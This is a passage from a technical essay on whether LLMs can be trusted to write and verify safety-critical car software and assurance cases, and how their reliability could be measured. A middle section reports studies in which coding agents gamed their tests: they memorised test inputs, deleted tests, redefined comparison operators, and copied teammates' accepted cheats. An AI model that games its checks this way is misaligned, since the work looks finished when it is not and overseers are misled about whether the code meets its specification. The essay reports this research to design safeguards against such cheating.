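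The resulting report lists, for each requirement, what the verifier established, how it did so, and what remains unchecked. Sion and April avoid a single trust score because nobody has shown how to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number.

### What the builder's own tests missed

Sion and April tried separating the builder from the verifier on three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking, and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves and had two other LLMs write the specifications, faults and hidden tests for the other two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder. One verifier was the same model in a fresh session, and the other was GPT-5.5. Each service went through five runs.

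The builder's final program passed all the visible and hidden tests in all 15 runs, so Sion and April had to compare the sets of tests using 46 faults seeded in correct versions of the services. The table shows the average percentage of these faults that each set detected.

| Source of the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 85.1 |
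| Same model, fresh session, phase A only | 84.3 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| Same model, fresh session, phase B only | 91.4 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Same model, fresh session, both phases | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.1 |

With both phases, the fresh session did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults and worse on one, with no difference on the other 34. The advantage is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but it came entirely from two of the three services. The builder tended to implement a subtle rule correctly but not test it. For example, it tied payment retries to the user, as it should have, but its tests would still have passed if a later change had tied them to the login session instead.

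GPT-5.5 detected no more faults overall than the builder's own tests. The study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task, so the result doesn't show that a different provider's model is useless as a verifier. It also doesn't show that a fresh session of the same model is independent enough, because the builder never misread the specification and there was no misreading for the verifier to share. The circles in Ron and colleagues' experiment suggest that such shared mistakes occur, even between models from different companies.

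An LLM verifier can also write a test that expects the wrong answer, which Sion and April call a false oracle. False oracles made up 0.7% of the tests from the fresh session with both phases and 2.3% of those from GPT-5.5. The first measurements were 7 to 11%, depending on the verifier, because the software that ran the tests called some tests without the inputs they needed. The builder had pointed this out when it rejected the resulting complaints.

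Even a few false oracles cause trouble if one failed test is enough to stop a release. After the correction, the tests from the fresh session would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. If a verifier writes 100 tests, each with a 0.7% chance of error, the chance of at least one false oracle is about 50%. Someone therefore has to examine the disputed tests. The study couldn't show how often the verifier would stop a faulty program, because the builder never produced one.

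Sion and April also gave the verifiers the specification directly, without a contract, so the contract remains untested. Still, 91% of Phase A runs produced at least one question about the specification, which suggests that writing tests before seeing the code is a good way to find ambiguities.

### Agents that game their tests

The builder in that study behaved well, but coding agents don't always. An agent that keeps working until the tests pass may find a way to pass them without meeting the specification, which researchers call reward hacking. Sion and April cite SpecBench, a benchmark on which leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Some of their programs had memorised the test inputs. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Some agents deleted the tests, and others redefined the comparison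 operators that the tests used.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how such cheating spreads. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions prohibited writing special code to pass it, but they could report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents working alone who were told in one extra sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

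In teams, the agents could read a record of one another's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

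These rates depend heavily on the model and the setting. Most of the detailed experiments used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

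This gives a carmaker good reason to keep the verifier's tests from the builder, as Sion and April propose, and to remove rejected cheats from shared records instead of just labelling them. Agents also need a way to report a faulty test without failing the task. Suppose a test wrongly expects a threshold of 1.2 seconds at 80 km/h, when the minimum is 1.4. A cheating agent could pass it by adding a special case for 80 km/h. Hidden tests at 70 and 90 km/h would still pass, but the car would brake too late at 80.

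### Checks that don't need another LLM

Conventional programs can check code without relying on any LLM's judgement. The simplest is the compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 pieces of LLM-written code that had failed to compile or had crashed, and found that even the largest models often make simple mistakes. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how common they are. But a compiler or a short test run finds many of them with little effort.

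Static analysis tools check code against fixed rules without running it. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for code that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software. None complied, and the number of violations ranged from 13 to 67. The most common was an automatic conversion between number types that can turn a negative value into a large positive one. The test was small, with one prompt per chatbot, and the models are now old. In the more recent comparison at AUMOVIO, LLM-written code had fewer violations than the engineers' code. Umer's more lasting finding may be that ChatGPT corrected a violation when he showed it the tool's message. An LLM can use such a tool to improve its code, and the tool's results don't depend on the LLM's assessment of its own work.

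But a threshold of 1.2 seconds breaks no coding rule. To rule out that fault at every speed, engineers need a proof.

*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a bounded model checker of the same name that can provide independent evidence. The tool translates a program into a logical formula, adds the negation of the property that engineers want to prove, and passes the result to another program, called a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they show how the program can violate the property. If no such values exist, the program has the property, at least up to a fixed number of steps.

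That limit matters for software that runs in a loop. If the braking decision runs 100 times a second, a check of 500 steps covers only five seconds of driving. K-induction can remove the limit. The checker first shows that the property holds for the first k steps. It then shows that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next step. If both checks succeed, the property holds however long the car drives.

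LLMs can help with this work without anyone having to trust them. Such proofs often need a loop invariant, a statement that remains true each time the program goes through a loop. Useful invariants can be hard to find, and Dantas and colleagues describe using LLMs to suggest them. If a suggestion is false, the checker can't prove it, and the engineers lose only some time. LLMs have also repaired faulty code with ESBMC as the checker, and Dantas and colleagues report a first industrial use of AI agents combined with model checking, in a framework called NVIDIA-OpenSMA. Cordeiro is ESBMC's lead developer and co-founded a company based on it, so these reports are not independent. The proofs depend less on who reports them, because others can rerun the checker.

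Aviation authorities already have rules for such evidence. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, alongside DO-178C.

### One property that can be proved, and one that can't

Suppose the specification for the braking decision assumes that the car can decelerate at a = 8 m/s². Engineers want to prove that the threshold is at least v/2a whenever the car approaches a stopped vehicle at a speed v from 10 to 145 km/h. An LLM has written code that stores the correct threshold at 20 km/h intervals and uses the next lower entry for speeds in between.

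Tests at 80 and 100 km/h pass, but at 99 km/h the code uses the 80 km/h entry of about 1.4 seconds, when the minimum is about 1.7. The model checker uses the solver to search for a speed at which the threshold is too low, and it finds one, such as 99 km/h. The engineers change the code to use the next higher entry and extend the table to 160 km/h. The solver then finds no such speed, so the property holds throughout the range. The same check would expose a special case for 80 km/h, however the agent had disguised it.

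People want to know whether the car will stop before it hits the vehicle ahead. No analysis of the code can prove this, because it also depends on the road. On a slippery road, the car might slow at only 4 m/s². If it starts to brake at 80 km/h with 1.4 seconds to go, as the specification allows, it will still be travelling at about 57 km/h when it hits the other vehicle. The proof correctly shows that the code meets the specification, but the specification is wrong for that road.

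Engineers could add road conditions to the specification and prove a new property, but they would first have to realise these mattered. According to an FAA report on the reasoning behind DO-178C, software might satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function if those requirements don't properly reflect what the system needs. Tests on wet roads and reports from drivers can reveal such a mistake, but a second verifier that works from the same specification probably won't.

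The fourth view is therefore most convincing for code with a precise specification. It is harder to apply when the LLM writes the requirements or the hazard analysis, because earlier documents may not be precise enough to check them against. The best independent evidence may then be a second analysis by engineers who haven't seen the LLM's version, like the engineers' own lists of clauses in the assurance case.

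## Fifth view: no reliance before benefit is shown

Independent checks work best when engineers can compare an LLM's output with something outside the LLM, but for a safety argument they have very little to compare it with. No compiler rejects a weak inference, and no solver can prove that a list of doubts is complete. Supporters of the fifth view therefore want engineers not to rely on an LLM for such work until the people who want to use it have shown that the results are at least as good as before. Regulators place a similar burden of proof on the maker of a new drug.

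Proponents of this view have looked most closely at LLMs that write or assess assurance cases, the structured arguments of the third view. Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center kept hearing people in certification propose this use of LLMs, and wanted to know whether any science supported the enthusiasm. Even the FAA, the American aviation regulator, suggests in its AI safety roadmap that AI could generate certification documents automatically.

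### Fourteen works, eight tests

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) identifies 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed using LLMs to generate all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters (reasons to doubt part of a case), and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic. The hoped-for benefits included better results than fallible people achieve alone in twelve works and lower costs in six. Only eight described any test of how well the LLM did the job.

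In four of the works, researchers quizzed the LLM. One team asked 13 questions about a notation for assurance cases, such as how many kinds of element it has, and set six small exercises, such as drawing a goal with two sub-goals. The answers are in manuals that anyone can find online, so an LLM can pass by repeating them. Graydon and Lehman also think it is a mistake to treat a diagram of an argument as the argument itself, as these tests do. An LLM could draw a flawless diagram in which the top claim is about wet roads but all the evidence comes from dry roads.

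Six works tested whether an LLM could reproduce human-written arguments or defeaters. A close match is weak evidence, because the examples came from papers published before the LLMs' training data was collected, and the LLMs may have memorised them. Most of the examples were also small academic ones that leave out much of what aviation standards require, and nobody had established that they were worth copying. Some researchers found that the LLM produced the wrong number of defeaters, although nobody knows how many there should be.

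Other tests compared several LLMs or prompts. These comparisons can help a developer improve a tool, but researchers usually scored the output against a human-written original, which raises the same problems. Even the best of four LLMs may do worse than an engineer working alone.

Graydon and Lehman conclude there is no evidence that LLMs can handle full safety arguments in any field. Nobody has tested LLMs properly on this task, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean that they have failed at it. However, Graydon and Lehman also see good reasons to think that using LLMs this way might reduce safety or save nothing.

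### What researchers would have to find out

They go through the safety process and arrive at 14 questions. Two are about how an LLM affects a system's design and the oversight of that design. Four are about whether the argument's authors still cite evidence well, notice when a quirk of the system calls for a different kind of evidence, look for more when they need it, and notice evidence against their claims. Six are about how readable the argument's structure and wording are, whether its form is familiar to readers, whether it follows best practice and goes into the right depth, and whether its authors notice counterarguments. The last two are about how well people assess the finished argument and what certification costs in total.

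Most of these questions are about people. An engineer who used to write the argument now supervises an LLM that writes it. This is a different task, and Graydon and Lehman say nobody knows how well people do it. A test of the LLM alone therefore can't show whether the engineer and the LLM together do better than the engineer did before.

The comparison also has to include simpler kinds of help. If an LLM is useful because it has learned common patterns of doubt, a printed checklist of those patterns might be just as useful. Engineers also do a hazard analysis anyway, which should already contain some of the published defeaters, such as a power failure. Graydon and Lehman argue that the hard part of an assurance case is the thinking, so automating the typing may save little.

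Graydon and Lehman ask only that an LLM do at least as well as the alternatives. People can write a worthless safety case without an LLM, as the one for the Nimrod aircraft shows. Graydon and Lehman accept that people make mistakes, but they don't think it follows that automation makes fewer.

### Translating claims into logic

Several studies do report benefits, some of them published after the survey. For one narrow task, Bloomfield gave Gemini Pro 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases and had it reduce each to a subject, a verb and an object, so that a program could reason with them. Gemini then turned the results back into English for comparison with the originals.

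The two versions matched directly for 101 claims, and another 148 were worded differently but kept the same meaning. The other 36, about 13%, lost or changed their meaning. One claim lost the words "internal and external" from a description of abnormal conditions. At this rate, a case with 20 claims would contain two or three altered ones, and a single altered premise can make a step in a deductive argument invalid.

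Translating back into English can also hide errors. One entry, "Threat assessment by system architecture", had no verb. If Gemini had wrongly supplied "is adequate" instead of "is performed", the English version would have repeated the mistake and looked consistent. Bloomfield considers LLMs useful assistants for this work but not a complete solution. The failures can also be useful, because a claim that is hard to formalise may itself be unclear.

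### Searching for defeaters

The most encouraging results come from the search for defeaters. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two assurance cases, one for the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one for a small drone's battery. They told it nothing else about the systems. People had already written 123 defeaters for these claims. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17.

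GPT-3.5 had trouble with unstated assumptions. One of the CERN claims depends on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not. For the drone, however, it suggested five plausible defeaters that people had overlooked, including bird attacks, which do happen.

Graydon and Lehman's worry about memorised examples doesn't apply to the drone case, because the research team had only recently written it. But the case has only six claims, and all five new defeaters are events, such as an unexpected power drain, that a good hazard analysis might find anyway. The match rate also doesn't measure how much time an engineer would waste on bad suggestions, and GPT-3.5's output was repetitive and included some far-fetched defeaters, such as budget constraints.

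Viger describes something closer to a trial with users, in which eight practitioners had an LLM suggest defeaters while they developed assurance cases. They added about 32% of its suggestions. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the LLM and about 23% only from the people. In a separate assessment of 171 defeaters, about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. Viger, Murphy and colleagues add that the developers of the two cases confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. These are good results for a quick and cheap method. But Viger describes no comparison group that spent the same time on a second look without an LLM, so part of the gain may have come from the second look itself.

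Viger also argues that mistakes matter less here than in other uses, because an invented defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence. This is mostly right, but a long list of doubts can still distract a team from the key ones. When Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the claims in a report on Hardens, a nuclear-safety software project, both found the main kinds of risk, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements. Gemini added doubts about the logic of the assurance case, and ChatGPT added some about version control. Both found the general class of the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, but neither named the defeater itself.

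Software might help by sorting the list. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) trained classifiers on the GPT-4-written defeaters from Viger's project. Two reviewers had graded each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it described the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from just below 0 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect. The best classifier averaged 0.84 for the flaw and the reason.

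That score overstates how well the classifier performs. A grade counted as correct if it matched either reviewer, and the reviewers disagreed on most of the test defeaters. Neither reviewer gave any test defeater a 0 for the flaw or the reason, so whenever they disagreed, one had chosen 1 and the other 2, and both answers counted as correct. The classifier chose 2 in 169 of 184 cases. It scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately.

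### Reviewing and writing whole cases

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four LLMs write 960 reviews of four published assurance cases. One of the researchers graded the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when its prompt included detailed steps and a sample review. Yu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can assist human reviewers but not replace them.

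The assurance case for a pain-relief infusion pump shows why. It contained a claim about overinfusion with no supporting evidence, which DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged a claim about underinfusion, which did have evidence. The two claims had the same label in the published diagram, which seems to have caused the error. All four LLMs missed some unsupported claims. They also rated the quality of the cases, and their agreement on this was close to what chance would produce.

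Yu and colleagues had no list of the real flaws in the four cases and no human reviews for comparison. The average of 1.95 therefore mainly shows that one researcher found the reviews helpful, not how many flaws a certification authority would still have to find.

LLMs have also written assurance cases. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to fill in ready-made argument patterns, and found that the models fell short of human experts. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, chose a more realistic task. Their AI agent searched the private documents of a company that makes a wildfire detector and wrote 70 cases about the product's compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, cases that an LLM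 can't have memorised.

Of the 356 items of evidence in these cases, 307 (86%) referred to a source document. This could help a small company that has to assess its own product and doesn't know which of its documents are relevant. The items without a source may also point to gaps in its records. But as Ikhwantri and colleagues say, the figure measures traceability, not correctness, and they had no human-written cases for comparison. They also trained a classifier to judge whether the evidence supports a claim. It was right 88% of the time, but was tested on only 24 pairs. The manager responsible for the product, also a co-author, considered 42% of a sample of the classifier's decisions technically correct.

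### Two kinds of struggle

Most of these studies evaluate text, not the understanding that people gain from writing a case. Bloomfield distinguishes the struggle that produces this understanding from struggle that just gets in the way, such as searching hundreds of pages for a test report or correcting cross-references.

A tool that finds the test report saves time and probably does no harm, but one that takes over the struggle to justify a claim can make a car less safe, even if its text is excellent. Suppose an engineer has to justify the claim that the car stops from 80 km/h. As she writes that this assumes a dry road, she wonders what happens in the rain and asks the colleague who chose the braking threshold, who then changes it. If an LLM wrote the justification, it might state the same assumption more clearly. The engineer would see that it is true and approve it, and the threshold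 would stay the same. An assessor who compared the two documents might prefer the LLM's, although the engineer's led to a safer car.

If the carmaker later switches to tyres with less grip, the engineer who wrote her own argument is also more likely to remember which claims depend on the road surface. Graydon and Lehman similarly warn that automation could make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short.

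Bloomfield found that discussing defeaters with an LLM helped him understand the issues, and he doesn't conclude that engineers should avoid LLMs. He is working on a tool that assembles the structure of an assurance case from written theories about how particular kinds of claim can be justified. Reviewers would then concentrate on whether the theories are sound and apply to the system. He calls the rest "knitting". This division of labour is sensible, provided that reviewers use the time saved to examine the theories. Bloomfield notes that the theories are hard to understand and that nobody has studied how people would review them.

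### What better models would change

The models in these studies are now old.

| Study | Model | Material | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gohar and Lutz | GPT-3.5 | 67 claims from two cases | Defeaters that people had already written |
| Viger | GPT-4 | Two industrial cases and a trial with eight practitioners | The practitioners' own defeaters |
| Bloomfield, on formalisation | Gemini Pro | 285 claims from real cases | None |
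| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Four published cases | None |
| Ikhwantri and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | One company's private documents | None |

Even Ikhwantri and colleagues, who published in August 2026, used a fairly small model so they could run it locally and keep the documents private. Developers have since released far more capable models, and the error rates in these studies don't apply to them.

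Better models resolve many of the objections about errors of fact. Graydon and Lehman show a Google AI summary about safety cases for "PES", which presumably stood for programmable electronic systems. The summary treated PES as protective equipment and recommended masks and gloves. Newer models should make fewer mistakes like this, drop fewer qualifiers from claims and overlook fewer unsupported goals.

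Newer models don't solve the problem of memorised examples, and may make it worse. CoDefeater and Viger's project put their defeaters online, so a model trained since then may have seen the answers. Size is also still a problem, because the infusion pump case has only 27 elements, and a perfect review of it would be weak evidence about a case of 500 pages. The collider case has 506 elements, but GPT-3.5 received only one claim at a time. However good the model is, a study without a baseline can't show that engineers do better with it than with a checklist. The concern about understanding could grow, because engineers may read less closely as the output improves.

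A team that waits for proof before using an LLM may miss a defeater that the LLM would have found, and so put a vehicle with that fault on the road. Engineers now have to justify using AI, but Bloomfield expects that they will one day have to justify not using it. For now, the evidence supports letting an LLM suggest defeaters after the engineers have done much of the thinking and finished their own list, which is when the practitioners in Viger's study found it especially useful. No one has yet produced strong enough evidence to support letting an LLM write the assurance case.

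### A trial with planted flaws

Graydon and Lehman want experiments on how people perform with these tools. A convincing experiment could use a real braking system whose documents have never been public. The organisers would plant 20 flaws in the design, the evidence and the argument, such as a missing test with a loaded car or a threshold that is right only for dry roads. They would then know which flaws there were to find and wouldn't have to rely on expert grades. The two reviewers who graded Viger's defeaters barely agreed.

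Teams of engineers would build an assurance case for the system in a fixed number of hours. The organisers would assign them at random to one of four ways of working:

- without any aid
- with a checklist of common argument patterns and defeaters
- with an LLM that suggests defeaters after the team has made its own list
- with an LLM that drafts the whole case while the team supervises.

The organisers would count the planted flaws that each team found, its false alarms, and the design changes it asked for. A month later, they would tell each team that the car was getting a heavier battery and different tyres, and ask it to explain, without consulting the documents, which claims no longer held. This would test each team's understanding, which a comparison of the finished texts does not measure.

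The trial would be expensive. If the share of flaws found varies between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the organisers would need about 16 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two groups, and about 36 for a 10-point difference. New models would probably come out before the trial ended, but if the organisers kept the system and its flaws secret, they could test the next model on the same material and reuse the results of the teams without an LLM.

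If the teams that supervised an LLM found at least as many flaws as the checklist teams and explained the changes equally well, that would meet the sceptics' condition for this kind of work. If they produced better documents but gave worse explanations, companies would have good reason to leave the argument to engineers and use LLMs to find the test reports.

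## Can the reliability of a language model be measured?

Several of the five views depend on an estimate of how often an LLM gets a task wrong. Without one, a company can't set a limit on unnoticed mistakes, and nobody can write an assurance case that covers a drafting process's future drafts as well as its existing ones. Engineers have estimated failure rates for ordinary software for decades, and since 2025 a group of researchers, several of them at the University of Warwick, has adapted the methods to LLMs. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the dispute is about its assumptions.

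### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its score is not a reliability figure, because a reliability figure must refer to a stated number of tasks in a stated environment.

The score has no operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions. It got 91% right on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 55% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice questions at high-school level. A user whose work resembles BoolQ nine times out of ten would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. The same change would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 89% to 85%.

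The score also has no stated period. An LLM that gets 99% of its tasks right has a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without a failure. Finally, a score describes tasks the LLM has already done and doesn't predict how it will do on future ones. An LLM with 90 correct answers out of 100 and one with 9,000 out of 10,000 both score 90%, but the true success rate could plausibly be from 82% to 95% in the first case and within one percentage point of 90% in the second.

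Many benchmarks are also designed to find weaknesses rather than to measure reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares them to driving lessons, in which an instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres. A reliability test is more like the driving exam. The number of weaknesses is a poor guide to how often a system fails. In a classic study of IBM software, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in some 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, an LLM that fails many unusual benchmark tasks may still suit a carmaker that never sets such tasks.

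### The targets, and what they apply to

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions, which it grades by safety integrity level (SIL). If a function acts only occasionally, such as an emergency plant shutdown, the target is a probability of failure on demand, the chance of failure each time it is needed. If it acts continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces these targets and the amount of failure-free use that an advisory annex specifies for reusing existing software.

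| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

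Civil aviation has a target at the top of this range. Passenger aircraft should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Littlewood and Strigini don't consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

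None of these figures is a target for software alone. The IEC 61508 targets apply to a complete safety function, such as the sensors, logic and valves that together shut down a plant. If the valves account for half of the permitted failures, the sensors and logic together can account for only the other half. The aviation figure excludes software faults, and a software level under DO-178C does not imply a failure rate.

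An LLM that drafts test scenarios has no ready-made reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini would derive one by analysing the larger system. Suppose a carmaker can accept a serious error in one out of 10,000 finished scenarios. If its checks catch nine out of ten serious errors, the LLM can be allowed a serious error in one out of 1,000 scenarios. If nobody checks the scenarios, the LLM has to meet the limit of one in 10,000.

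### How many tasks without a failure?

Suppose an LLM fails each task with probability p, and the result of one task has no effect on the others. The LLM then completes n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers want n to be large enough that an LLM this bad, or worse, would probably have failed at least once. For a confidence level C, the chance of a lucky run must be no more than 1 − C, so the smallest sufficient n satisfies

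(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, so the number of failure-free tasks needed is roughly 3 divided by p, the failure rate limit. To show that the LLM fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, engineers need 2,995 tasks without a failure. For less than once in 100,000, they need 299,572. The IEC 61508 annex uses the same arithmetic for the strict end of each range. The 95% means that an LLM that failed more often than the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

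The test can allow one failure if the engineers decide this in advance, but it then needs about 4,740 tasks instead of 2,995. If they respond to a failure by changing the prompt, they have a different system and have to restart the test.

The effort needed to measure reliability depends on whether an engineer or a program checks the answers. At 15 minutes per scenario, an engineer needs 750 hours to check 3,000 scenarios and more than 40 working years to check 300,000. If a program can check the answers, the measurement mainly takes computing time. Reliability is therefore easiest to measure on tasks with good automatic checks, where a company has less need to trust the LLM.

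### Where testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem by asking what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer had no earlier knowledge of the system, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it would have to be tested for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Similarly, when an LLM has drafted 3,000 scenarios correctly, the chance that it will draft the next 3,000 correctly is only about a half.

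Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA published "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software." Daniels and Tudor cite it for the enormous number of operating hours needed to measure such reliability by testing.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove this limit. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers tried to fix the cause of each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later fixes improve reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

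Direct testing can measure LLM failure rates of about one in 1,000 on a task, and may be able to measure one in 10,000 if a program can judge the answers. Most companies cannot use it to verify failure rates as low as those for SIL 4, and no one can use it to verify the aviation target.

### HIP-LLM: from test results to a forecast

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a method called HIP-LLM, for "hierarchical imprecise probability". Engineers first divide an LLM's tasks into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python problems and data-science problems. They then count attempts and successes in each subdomain. A success in one subdomain also raises the estimate for the others in its domain, because the method assumes that related tasks draw on the same skills. This helps most in subdomains with little data. The method treats separate domains, such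 as coding and law, as unrelated.

Like the Littlewood–Strigini calculation, HIP-LLM is Bayesian: engineers start with a prior belief and update it with test results. People often disagree about the prior, so HIP-LLM uses a set of priors and reports the range of answers they produce. In a simplified example, suppose an LLM interprets nine out of ten clauses correctly, and each prior counts as one to three imaginary successes plus one to three imaginary failures. The estimated success rate is then between 10/14 and 12/14, or 71% and 86%. With 900 successes in 1,000 attempts, the choice of prior hardly matters, because the range shrinks to between 89.7% and 89.9%.

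The last step is to weight the subdomains by the operational profile. If subdomain i makes up a share wᵢ of the work and the LLM succeeds there with probability θᵢ, the probability of completing n tasks without a failure is

R(n) = (w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …)ⁿ

HIP-LLM averages this over the remaining uncertainty about each θ.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, with two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They had no data on real use, so they weighted each benchmark in the profile by its size, which made about 85% of the tasks reading questions. The estimated chance of success on the next task was between 80% and 87% for all four models. The chance of succeeding on every task in a run fell quickly as the run got longer. At 87% per task, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 25%. All four models are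 now old, so these figures matter less than whether the method works.

The evidence that HIP-LLM's forecasts are accurate is mixed. They rank GPT-4o second of four models, but weighting its scores in the same paper by the stated profile gives about 68%, the lowest of the four. In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%, HIP-LLM came within about 1.6 percentage points when data were scarce, and simpler methods did about as well. With ten times as much data, some of HIP-LLM's median estimates lie outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so those figures must contain a mistake. The case for HIP-LLM therefore rests on its reasoning, which makes engineers state the profile and the prior and shows how much the answer depends on them. Nobody has shown that its forecasts are more accurate than those of simpler methods.

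### Whose tasks?

In November 2026 Zhao, who helped develop HIP-LLM, argued that a reliability figure should apply to particular users and conditions instead of a model in general. Two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates if one of them often enters inputs it can't handle. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure.

Zhao gives a hypothetical example of an LLM that answers customers' billing questions. The company will accept the system only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure, such as wrong advice or the disclosure of private data. Tests suggest a failure rate of 1.8%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept the system. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would produce these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need about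 1,400 conversations to bring the upper limit below 2.5%.

A carmaker could make a similar claim about one team, one model version and one task, such as drafting braking scenarios from regulations. It would learn the profile from a log of the team's requests. But the log may contain very few of the rare cases that matter most, such as an unusual regulation. Using the LLM may also change the profile. If engineers find that the LLM handles simple clauses well, they will probably give it harder ones, and the measured failure rate will no longer apply.

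A profile can also be too coarse, for example if it records how often engineers ask for a braking scenario but not how they word the request. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, by up to 76 percentage points. Shuffling the sensor list in Munich had a similar effect on GPT-4o. A test in which every request follows the same template is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the model will be for engineers who write their own prompts. Zhao proposes that testers sample different wordings in the proportions that users produce them, but nobody has yet tried the whole approach on a working system.

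### Ninety runs or nine tasks?

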